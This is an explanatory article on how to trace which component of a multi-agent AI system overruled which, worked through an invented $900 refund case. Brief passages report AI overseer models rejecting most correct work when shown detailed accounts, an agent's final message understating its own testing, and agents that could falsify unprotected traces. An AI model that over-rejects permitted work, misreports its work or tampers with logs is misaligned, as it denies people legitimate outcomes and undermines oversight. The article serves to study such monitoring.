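# Explaining Overrides in AI Systems: Tracing Which Component Overruled Which, and Why

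## What an override is and what a record of it can show

Many AI systems that look like a single assistant have several parts working on each request. One language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) may draft a reply, a second may check the draft, and a hand-written filter may block anything that contains a card number. A person may also be able to veto the reply. When these parts disagree, the user sees one result and usually no sign of the disagreement. Explaining an override means finding out which part overruled which, and why.

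A component is any part of an AI system that can propose, change or block a decision: an agent, a judge model, a filter, a rule, a person, or a mechanism inside one model. An override occurs when one component's proposal takes effect instead of another component's different proposal. A checker therefore overrides nothing if it agrees with the draft or if its objection has no effect.

An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by taking actions or sending messages. It might query a database, read the result and then send an email. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents a run of these steps as a sequence (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes and oₜ is the observation it receives. The stored record of a run is called its trace. It holds, in order, whichever messages,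 tool calls, outputs and written reasoning the engineers chose to keep.

### A refund on hold

We use one invented example throughout. An online retailer has a refund agent that handles requests under rules like those in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a paper on language models that grade the work of agents. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised, and escalate the case if the customer is ineligible. A customer requests a $900 refund for a camera. The refund agent follows its steps and approves $900. A fraud agent, which reads the same request and the account history, answers "hold". A supervisor model reads both messages and chooses the fraud agent's answer, so the refund is not paid.

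The trace of this run contains three messages and a payment status. The refund agent's proposal was clearly overruled, but it is less clear which component overruled it, because the fraud agent was the first to propose a hold and the supervisor imposed it.

Parts of the computation within each of these agents can also compete. A model splits its input into short pieces of text and passes them through a stack of layers, computing numbers called activations along the way. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it. A later layer can therefore cancel or outweigh what an earlier one added, and the output may show no sign of this.

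For many models, the trace includes a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer or action. For example, the supervisor might write a paragraph weighing the two messages before it writes "hold". The trace usually doesn't include the model's activations.

### Four ways of being overruled

The refund agent could have lost in other ways, and each would have left different evidence behind.

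An override can come from a fixed rule. The payment software, for example, might hold every refund above $500 that carries a fraud flag, regardless of any model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, recommends explicit priority rules that define which role takes precedence for each type of task. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a design in which a central "meta-agent" rejects any proposal that would break an invariant (a condition that must always hold) and logs each refusal with the invariant concerned. Such a record comes close to a full explanation because the logged reason is the condition that the software applied.

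The handbook's alternative to priority rules is a meta-agent that only arbitrates. It also describes a debate pattern, in which several agents argue for different positions and a judge agent decides. This is override by a judge's verdict, and the supervisor in the refund case works this way. The verdict's authority is as clear as a rule's, but its grounds are harder to establish because they depend on whatever led a language model to select one message over another.

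A component can also lose a dispute by giving in to its peers. Suppose the agents talk among themselves without the supervisor, and the refund agent changes its answer to "hold" after reading "hold" from the fraud agent and two others. The final messages are unanimous, so a reader who looks only at the end of the trace finds no dispute. Even the change of answer doesn't prove that the refund agent yielded to its peers, since a model may revise its answer merely because it is asked to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a change as strict conformity only if the agent keeps its first answer when it reconsiders without seeing its peers' answers, and moves to a peer's answer once it sees them. This test leaves open whether the agent has changed its mind or only its statement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) poses that question and treats activations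 as a proxy for the agent's private view.

Finally, one component can overrule another inside a single model. While the fraud agent processes a request, one internal mechanism may push towards "approve" and another towards "hold", and the second may suppress the first. The trace then records only the agent's answer, "hold". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which signals that a name is familiar suppress a default tendency to decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* also concerns the conflict between refusing a question and answering it. The components in these cases are patterns of activation, and researchers have to identify them before they can say that one overruled another.

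### Four questions about one hold

A person who wants the refund case explained may be asking any of four things:

1. Whose proposal took effect?
2. Under what rule or authority did it take effect?
3. Would the result have differed without the overruling component?
4. What computation produced that component's choice?

A good trace usually shows whose proposal took effect, if it records the action as well as the decision. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish deciding, which is committing to an option, from executing, which is carrying it out. In practice, the action can differ from the decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a spacecraft mission control scenario in which a user selects "Reject", the interface records the choice, and the workflow submits the command anyway. In the refund case, the supervisor's message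 is evidence of a decision to hold, but only the payment ledger shows whether the $900 left the account.

Even if the ledger confirms the hold, the authority behind it is still unknown, because different rules can turn the same messages into different outcomes. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) defines two such rules, which apply to an original proposal a₀ and a reviewer's response r. Under broad override, the outcome is the recommendation in r if software can parse r, and a₀ otherwise. Under an evidence gate, the recommendation replaces a₀ only if r contains a valid record that a₀ violates a binding constraint and that the replacement satisfies it. Software checks that record against the task data, so the reviewer's assertion alone is not enough.

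The two rules lead to different outcomes in the refund case. The supervisor writes "hold, the account looks unusual" and cites no constraint. Under broad override the hold takes effect, but under the evidence gate the customer gets $900, even though the messages are the same. Both rules have drawbacks that follow from their form. The gate protects a correct refund from an unfounded objection, which broad override does not, but it also blocks a sound objection that cites no violated constraint. A trace that omits the rule in force therefore leaves out part of what decided the case, even if it preserves every message.

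Even if the supervisor had the authority to order the hold and used it, the order may have made no difference, because the payment software may have been about to freeze the refund anyway. Negligence law deals with this problem by separating duty, breach, causation and harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed audit system for groups of agents and machines, adopts the same separation, so it can record that an agent breached a duty and that the breach did not change the outcome.

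The question of difference has a formal version. Let components 1 to n make the proposals a₁, …, aₙ, and let a selection function g turn these proposals into an outcome. The function g stands for everything that resolves a disagreement, including priority rules, time limits and a supervisor's power to decide. Component j overrules component i if their proposals differ, the outcome is aⱼ, and the outcome would have been aᵢ had j been silent. With ∅ for silence in j's place:

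g(a₁, …, aⱼ, …, aₙ) = aⱼ  and  g(a₁, …, ∅, …, aₙ) = aᵢ

This is a "but-for" test of causation, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) traces the test to the philosopher David Hume.

The arguments of g are the outputs of the refund agent, the fraud agent and the supervisor, in that order. The recorded run gives g(pay, hold, hold) = hold. The supervisor overruled the refund agent if, in addition, g(pay, hold, ∅) = pay, meaning that the retailer's software would have paid the refund if the supervisor had sent nothing. This condition holds if the software pays every approved refund unless the supervisor stops it, but fails if the software freezes every flagged refund until the supervisor releases it. The trace of the actual run could be identical in both cases. In the second case, the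 test finds no overruling component, because the flag and the supervisor's order would each have been enough to hold the refund. Ali's two rules set this default explicitly by letting the original proposal stand when the reviewer gives no usable response.

A trace contains the value of g for the proposals that the components actually made. Applying the definition also requires the value of g for a run that never took place. If g is a short piece of code, an engineer can work out that value by reading the code. If language models do part of the selecting, someone has to rerun the process with one step changed and see whether the result changes, which is called counterfactual replay.

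To replay a case without one component's message, an engineer must choose whether to keep the other components' recorded answers or run those components again, a choice the formula doesn't show. Suppose the engineer removes the fraud agent's message but keeps the supervisor's recorded answer. The outcome is still a hold, so the fraud agent appears to have had no influence. If the supervisor instead reads the case again without that message and approves the payment, the fraud agent appears decisive. Both results are correct, but the first isolates the fraud agent's power to settle the outcome directly, while the second includes its influence through the supervisor. "The fraud agent made no difference" is therefore an incomplete account of the refund without a description of what the replay held fixed.

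If the replay shows that the $900 would have gone out without the supervisor, the reason for the supervisor's hold is still unknown. The supervisor may have used the account's history, followed whichever message came last in its input, or reacted to the word "fraud" wherever it appeared. Each of these would produce the same hold and the same replay result. Telling them apart requires varying the supervisor's input or examining its activations while it processes that input. Its chain of thought may also include a reason, but that reason is another output of the model whose choice needs explaining.

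### Faithful and plausible reasons

Suppose the supervisor's chain of thought reads: "Hold. The delivery address changed two days before the order." Most people would accept this explanation because it is specific, fits the verdict, and resembles what a human fraud investigator might write. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The supervisor's explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the address change actually led the supervisor to hold the order.

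An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, generates a text to explain the model's decision. The component learns to imitate those explanations, but nothing ensures that its text reflects how the model reached the decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge mistakes for the model's own. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

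Asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, meaning help towards the user's goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

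One workable way to test an explanation is to change one factor and check whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that factor. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. They insert the word "secretly" and check whether the answer changes, for example from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. Under their working definition, a faithful explanation mentions the factor if and only if it changed the decision.

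For the refund, an engineer could get the supervisor's verdict on the file with and without the address change. If the verdict is "hold" both times, the address change made no difference in this comparison, and the stated reason fails the test. If swapping the order of the two agents' messages changes the verdict to "pay", and the reasoning never mentions their order, the explanation omits an influence on the verdict. Cheah and colleagues call this observable influence a proxy, which they use because they cannot access the corresponding computation inside the model. The test identifies inputs that affected the verdict but does not trace the steps between input and verdict.

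They also separate two meanings of "faithful". Reasoning has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness if the decision depends on it. The supervisor's written reasoning could have one without the other. Suppose the word "fraud" makes the supervisor more likely to choose a hold, but it writes a justification based on the delivery address and then bases its verdict on that justification. Changing the justification would change the verdict, so the reasoning is causally faithful, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because it omits the influence of the word "fraud". For agents that act over many steps, Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient", and recommend linking each stated intention to the corresponding action, tool output and change of state to reveal gaps between the agent's stated intentions and its actions.

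None of these checks can show that an explanation is completely faithful. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model's reasoning. They propose instead to assess how faithful explanations are for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. The supervisor's stated reasons might be reliable when an address has changed but worthless when the order of the messages changes the verdict. A retailer that knew this would know which holds to send to a person.

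## Recording an override: event logs, evidence graphs and legal duties

An engineer who investigates the held refund a month later has only what the retailer's software stored at the time. The log of a long task can contain hundreds of messages and tool calls, and nothing in it marks the few that settled a particular decision. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that turns such a log into a graph, so that a reviewer can start from a conclusion and work back to the evidence behind it.

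### From events to evidence in LEDGER

LEDGER runs beside an agent without changing it. The prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can use hooks to notify an outside program when a session starts, when the user submits a prompt, before and after a tool call, when the agent asks for permission, and when it stops. Each time, LEDGER adds the details to an event log and refreshes its copy of Codex's transcript. Kim and colleagues rely on the transcript for the complete history because the hooks may miss some tool calls.

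Ordinary code then sorts the rows of the transcript into trace records. These cover messages, tool calls and their results, the settings of each session and turn, and summaries of the agent's reasoning where Codex supplies them. Every trace record links back to its original row. If the code does not recognise a row, it writes a coverage record so that a reviewer can see the gap.

A language model, called the "tracer agent", then reads the trace records and groups them into evidence nodes. An evidence node can be a piece of work, such as a command and its output, or an object that a reviewer can open, such as a file, a patch or a plot. The tracer agent then groups the evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which are phases of the task. Each phase has one of six labels: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim.

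Finally, the tracer agent draws arrows between the nodes. There are six types:

- *frames*: a requirement or plan sets the context for later work
- *uses*: a piece of work takes an object as input
- *produces*: a piece of work creates or changes an object
- *informs*: a result shapes a later analysis, plan or action
- *checked_by*: a later validation step checks a change or result
- *supports*: evidence justifies a claim or a choice

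A reviewer who doubts a final claim can follow its "supports" arrows back to the work behind it and open the trace records. These records are more trustworthy than the graph, because fixed code produces them, while the graph's groups and arrows depend on a model's judgement. Kim and colleagues warn that these judgements can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records visible so that a reviewer can check the judgements against them.

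Their evaluation consists of two Codex sessions running GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent cleaned an hourly air-quality dataset and reported how pollution varied over the day. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked the failed run to the patches, the successful rerun, and the tables and plot in the final report. In the second session, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions treat missing nodes, added a guard and tested again. The agent's final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed separate tests for the original design and the later guard.

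These sessions show that LEDGER can produce a readable graph of real work, but not how often its arrows are right. Kim and colleagues ran no user study and reported no accuracy figures. They also leave open whether the tracer agent would build the same graph twice from the same session.

Both sessions also involve a single agent correcting its own work, so neither contains a dispute between components. None of the six arrow types means that one proposal contradicted or defeated another. In a LEDGER graph of the refund, the fraud agent's message would support the supervisor's hold, while the refund agent's approval could at most "inform" it. A person's veto would not be marked as a veto either, because LEDGER puts a user's corrections in the same category as requests and clarifications.

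*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and defines a wider set of relations, including contradiction and invalidation. It also separates evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influence it. For instance, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. In the refund case, if the word "fraud" alone tipped the supervisor towards a hold, the fraud agent's message influenced the verdict, but it supports the verdict only if the account history justifies the suspicion. A graph that uses the same arrow for influence and support would make a baseless hold look justified.

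### An override record for the refund

An override record puts the parts of a dispute into one entry. The table below shows this record for the $900 refund, with details invented where needed. The last column compares it with a plain log that stores only the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls.

| Field | Entry for the refund | In a plain log of calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled proposal | Refund agent: pay $900 | The text, but not that it lost |
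| Prevailing proposal | Fraud agent: hold; adopted by the supervisor | The text, but not that it won |
| What the refund agent saw | Request, order, refund policy, result of the eligibility check | Yes, if the log keeps full inputs |
| What the fraud agent saw | Request, account history | Yes, if the log keeps full inputs |
| What the supervisor saw | Case file, then the refund agent's message, then the fraud agent's | Yes, if the log keeps full inputs |
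| Versions | Model and instructions of each agent | The model, but perhaps not the version of its instructions |
| Rule and its version | Refund rule 3: the supervisor decides every refund that carries a fraud flag | No |
| Default | Pay an approved refund if the supervisor sends nothing | No |
| Authority | Supervisor model, under powers granted by the head of payments | No |
| Reason given | "The delivery address changed two days before the order", written before the verdict | The text |
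| Action executed | No transfer; the payment ledger lists $900 as frozen | No, unless a tool call froze the money |

A plain log of this run would contain three model calls and no payment. The missing payment is weak evidence of an override, because the log would look the same if the payment service had crashed or a time limit had expired. The action field removes this ambiguity by pointing to the ledger entry that froze the money.

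A log of model and tool calls can miss overrides made by rules in ordinary code. Suppose the payment software had held the refund because of its own $500 limit. Applying that limit involves no model and perhaps no tool, so the log might not show it. Such overrides can be the hardest to find in the log, even though they have the clearest reasons. An engineer can avoid this by making the payment software record each time a rule changes an outcome.

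The input and version fields are for counterfactual replay, which needs the exact text the supervisor read, in the original order, and the same model with the same instructions. The default field covers the rest of the but-for test. Without it, an engineer would have to find the code version running that day.

The reason field needs more caution, because a model may write a reason after reaching its verdict. The record should therefore name the supervisor as the author of the stated reason and include the time of writing, rather than present the reason as the cause of the hold.

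### Several agents with separate logs

Suppose each of the three agents keeps its own log. The refund agent's log ends with an approval and doesn't show that the money never left. The fraud agent's log ends with "hold". The supervisor's log contains the text of both messages, but no identifier linking that text to the entries in the other two logs. If the fraud agent sent two versions of its message, or if another program summarised it on the way, the engineer must match the entries by wording and time, and the clocks on separate machines may disagree. Because an override is a relation between entries, all three logs can be accurate without any of them recording it.

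Practitioners already run into this difficulty. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work with multi-agent systems at a multinational organisation. One described a loop of three agents and asked which agent should get what credit for a task, adding, "We still don't know the answer." Another wanted to know whether only two of five agents had made the change while the rest were just checking.

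One remedy is to move recording out of the agents and into a shared layer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes such a layer, the "agent mesh", through which agents must pass messages, tool calls and requests for human approval. The mesh allows, blocks or alters each one, or sends it to a person. It then writes an event with the agents involved, the parameters, the decision, the result of the policy check and the event's audit history. All events go into one stream, so the refund agent's approval and the order that stopped it would appear together, with a record of the policy check between them.

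This works only if nothing important bypasses the mesh, as Luo and Leon-Garcia state. The mesh also records its own decisions more fully than the agents' decisions. For example, if the supervisor prefers one message to another and the policy permits either result, the mesh logs an allowed message and no conflict.

Luo and Leon-Garcia's tests of their prototype illustrate why the authority field matters. They had a script approve every request for human review so that the runs could finish unattended, and the audit trail recorded this. If the trail had recorded only "approved", a later reader could have thought a person had approved the requests.

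#### OpenTelemetry

Engineers who cannot route everything through one layer can still give their logs common identifiers. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, does this with spans. Each span records one operation's name, start and end times, and any other attributes, along with the span's own identifier and that of the span that started it. Programs pass these identifiers along with each request, so monitoring tools can join spans from many machines into one tree.

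OpenTelemetry is extending its standard to language models. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. Greptime (2026) also lists a new event for evaluations, which might hold a supervisor's verdict. The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

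For the refund, OpenTelemetry would place the three agents' calls under a single workflow and put them in order. That solves the matching problem, but the link between two spans means only that one operation started another. The supervisor's span would look the same whether the supervisor accepted the fraud agent's proposal, the refund agent's or neither. None of the listed spans represents a choice between proposals, so the retailer would have to add the rule, the authority and the overruled proposal as custom attributes.

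#### W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV in 2013 as a standard for describing where data came from. It has three basic categories. Entities are things such as documents, messages or database entries. Activities use entities and generate new ones. Agents are responsible for activities, and can be a person, an organisation or any program.

In PROV terms, the two messages and the verdict are entities, and the supervisor's review is an activity that used both messages and generated the verdict. The supervisor is the agent associated with the review. PROV can also record that the supervisor acted on behalf of the head of payments and that the review followed a plan, in this case version 3 of the refund rule. The standard therefore has built-in ways to record the rule and the authority, two fields that a plain log leaves out.

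PROV has no built-in relation for recording that one component overruled another. It records that the review "used" both the approval and the hold, in the same sense. An engineer could add that the verdict derives from the fraud agent's message, or define a new relation meaning "overruled", but software written by others could not interpret the new relation without an explanation. PROV also does not specify how to establish that such a relation holds, so an engineer who records a derivation needs separate evidence for it.

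*AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, comes closer with a relation called "intervenes", for cases in which an agent or a person gives feedback on a task or corrects it. The software uses a language model to extract these relations from existing logs, and links each one to the lines that justify it so that a reader can check them. However, each relation points to the task as a whole, so it does not identify the competing proposals, and the software cannot recover a rule that is missing from the log.

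These records are also only as reliable as their storage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed were reported to protect traces against undetected changes. Without that protection, an agent or a person could falsify them.

### When a filter hands a request to another model

Anthropic documents a deployed system that supplies several of these fields. Some Claude models run with safety classifiers, filters that can stop a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can have a stopped request sent to a different Claude model within the same call. The response then contains a "fallback" block with the names of the first model and the model that took over, and the category of the refusal, such as "cyber". A separate list records each attempt and how much text the model read and wrote. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Fable 5 declines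 a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a simpler version for people who use the Claude apps, who see a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, also records which model served each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

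The fallback block shows whose answer took effect, which is the first question about an override, and gives a broad reason for the switch. It lacks several fields that the refund record has. The block identifies both models, but a classifier stopped the first one, and the documented fields include neither the classifier's version nor the passage that triggered it. That passage may not be in the user's message, because the classifiers also check web results, files and memory.

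The overruled proposal can also be missing. If a classifier stops a request before the first model has written anything, there is no proposal to preserve. If it intervenes partway through, a developer who streams the answer keeps the text that has already arrived. Without streaming, the response omits the unfinished text and includes only its length in the list of attempts.

The switch can also affect later turns. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, to avoid another attempt that the classifier would probably stop. These later answers carry no fallback block, because no model declined that turn. A developer can still identify them from the model's name and the list of attempts. But a log that stored only fallback blocks would contain one override, even if the classifier's original decision still determined which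 model answered ten messages later.

### How a detailed trace affects the reviewer

A fuller record gives a reviewer more to read, and in many systems the reviewer is another model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how the level of detail in a trace affects such reviewers. A trace here is a written account of the checks a first model claims to have made, which may not match what it did. In the refund case, the trace would be a message from the refund agent telling the supervisor that it verified the customer, looked up the order and read the policy.

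Chen and colleagues built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In each, a user asks for a restaurant that satisfies several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommends one that either satisfies all of them or fails exactly one. Five language models acted as overseers and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Whenever the restaurant failed a criterion, the evidence they saw included the review that showed the failure.

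Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account of the assistant's work. The account had four levels: no account, a four-step summary, a walk through every criterion, and a still longer version with a claim that one criterion had been double-checked. That claim was false in the cases with an error. The researchers also varied whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. Three runs of every combination came to 4,560 planned judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

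The false assurances did not fool the overseers. They rejected 99.3% of the flawed recommendations without an account and 100% with the longest one. The cost fell on correct work. When the reviews carried no restaurant names, the overseers together rejected 39% of correct recommendations without an account and 60% with either of the two longest. The figures differed widely between models:

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, longest account | Longest account, reviews labelled |
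|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

To interpret these results, Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad from its readiness to reject. Let H be the share of flawed recommendations that an overseer rejects and F the share of correct ones that it rejects. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two quantities are:

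d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to reject. Across all five overseers, d′ rose from 2.42 without an account to 2.68 with the longest account, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts made the overseers more suspicious without making them worse at discriminating.

That conclusion fits the pooled figures better than it fits those for the worst-affected model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Applying the formulas to that model's reported rates gives a drop in d′ from about 2.2 to about 0.7. An overseer that rejects all flawed work and 96% of correct work hardly distinguishes between them. The estimate is rough because d′ is hard to measure when the hit rate is near 100%, but it does not support the claim that only the threshold moved.

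Part of the problem was how the evidence was laid out. When reviews were not labeled with restaurant names, about 60% of the stated reasons for rejecting correct work were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the labels eliminated this reason. But even with labels, longer accounts raised false rejections in the three affected models, from 5% to 30% for Gemma. The overseer often treated a criterion that no review had confirmed as one that the restaurant had failed. Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence also gave no usable warning of its mistakes, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when the model rejected correct work and 94.9 when it accepted correct work.

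Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true of a bank's large transfers, but probably not of a retailer's thousands of small refunds.

The study covered only 19 tasks on one subject, and the decisive evidence was always on screen. When an error is hidden, a detailed account might help an overseer find it or might help conceal it. The results still give a reason to treat investigation and supervision as separate uses of a record. The retailer can store every field for a later investigation and show the supervisor only the evidence, labelled with the order and customer it concerns, without the refund agent's assurances about its own diligence.

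### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services. A retailer's refund system is probably not high-risk, but the same arrangement of two agents and a supervisor would be if the agents screened job applications, with one recommending an interview and the other a rejection.

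Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the period of use, the database searched and the people who verified a match. The article doesn't specify that the recruitment system's log must contain the two recommendations, the rule that decided between them or the supervisor's reason.

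Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. These powers apply to the system as a whole. The article does not cover one model overruling another before the system produces its output, and it does not require the person who overrides the system to record why.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, makes a decision that affects them based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

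In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, including Articles 12 and 14, through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

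It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from the high-risk rules, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general application date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged, which suggests the right already applies. A deployer could argue, however, that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

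None of the three articles expressly requires a record of why one component overruled another. Article 86 comes closest, because an internal override may have decided the case. But a rejected applicant could learn that an AI system screened her application and that an employment gap counted against her, without learning that one of the system's models had recommended an interview. The article does not make clear whether that disagreement is one of the "main elements" of the decision.

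## A decision calculated from an argument graph

The override record for the refund contains the supervisor's stated reason but does not show that this reason produced the hold. One remedy is to have software calculate the decision from the reasons. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Language models write arguments for and against several possible answers, a model scores each argument, and a fixed formula calculates the decision from the arguments and scores.

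### From a discussion to a graph

A model called the Orchestrator runs the discussion. It gives several "expert" models different specialisms. Each expert answers the question independently, and these answers are the main arguments. Every expert then agrees or disagrees with each main argument and gives reasons. The experts review one another's reasons, and each can rebut objections to its own.

ARGORA's software arranges the results into one tree per main argument, with that argument as the root. Every other argument has an arrow to the argument it addresses. The arrow marks support if the expert agreed and an attack if the expert disagreed. A rebuttal is always marked as an attack on the objection it answers.

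Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which represents its strength on its own. Its final strength also depends on the arguments that support or attack it. An argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its base score.

The Orchestrator rates each argument for relevance to the task, the reasoning or evidence it offers, and logical soundness. The software averages these three ratings to get the argument's base score. Jin and colleagues found that language models often gave ratings of 0.8 or more regardless of quality, so they instruct the Orchestrator to treat 0.5 as normal for an adequate argument.

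### The arithmetic of one refund

ARGORA's default formula is called DF-QuAD. Let w be an argument's base score. Let A be the product of (1 − s) over all its attackers, where s is an attacker's final strength, and let S be the same product over its supporters. A product with no terms equals 1. The argument's final strength σ is then:

σ = w + (1 − w)(A − S)/κ  if A ≥ S

σ = w − w(S − A)/κ  if A < S

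The constant κ controls how far other arguments can move the score, and a larger κ keeps σ closer to w. The examples below use κ = 1.

Suppose the claim "pay the $900" has a base score of 0.5. Its only supporter, with a strength of 0.6, is that the eligibility check authorised this amount. Its only attacker, with a strength of 0.8, is that the delivery address changed two days before the order. Then A = 0.2 and S = 0.4, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Without the attacker, A = 1 and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the retailer pays only when the final strength is at least 0.5, the attacker overruled the claim.

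The calculation starts at the outer ends of the tree and works towards the root, so a rebuttal can restore the claim. If the refund agent replies, with a score of 0.5, that the customer confirmed the new address, the attacker's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The claim's score then rises to 0.6, and the retailer pays.

ARGORA uses the same formula but no threshold. It chooses the main argument with the highest final strength. "Pay" at 0.4 would lose to "hold" at 0.6 but beat "hold" at 0.3, even though the arguments about paying are the same in both cases.

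### Removing one argument

To find out which arguments mattered, ARGORA deletes one arrow at a time and recalculates the root's strength. An argument's effect is the root's original strength minus its strength after the deletion. In the refund example, the attacker's effect is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the supporter's is 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. ARGORA uses these effects to report the most influential argument overall, the most influential one attached directly to the root, and the most influential chain from an outer argument to the root. It also lists each deletion that would change the winner on its own.

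These answers are exact. Each tree is finite and each argument points to only one other, so Jin and colleagues can prove that the formula gives a single set of strengths before and after a deletion. No model has to run again. Without such a formula, an engineer has to change an agent's output and observe what follows.

Deleting an argument leaves every other argument and score unchanged, just as a replay can reuse the other components' recorded answers. It therefore doesn't show what the experts would have written if nobody had mentioned the address.

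Deleting one arrow at a time can also miss arguments that jointly decide the outcome. Suppose there is a second attacker, also at 0.8. The claim falls to 0.32, and removing either attacker raises it only to 0.4, still below the threshold of 0.5. Neither attacker passes the but-for test, although removing both raises the claim to 0.8. ARGORA reduces this problem by discarding arguments whose wording closely resembles that of others in the tree, but two quite different arguments can each be sufficient to defeat the claim.

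The separate trees cause a similar problem. Suppose the address change also appears in the tree for "hold", as the only supporter of a claim with a base score of 0.5. "Hold" then has a strength of 0.9. Deleting the address change from the "pay" tree raises "pay" from 0.4 to 0.8, but "hold" still wins. Deleting it only from the "hold" tree lowers "hold" to 0.5, which is still higher than 0.4. If the software deleted it from both trees, "pay" would win by 0.8 to 0.5. Jin and colleagues suggest that a decision is robust if no single deletion changes the winner. By that definition this decision is robust, even though it depends entirely on the address change.

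### How often the arguments helped

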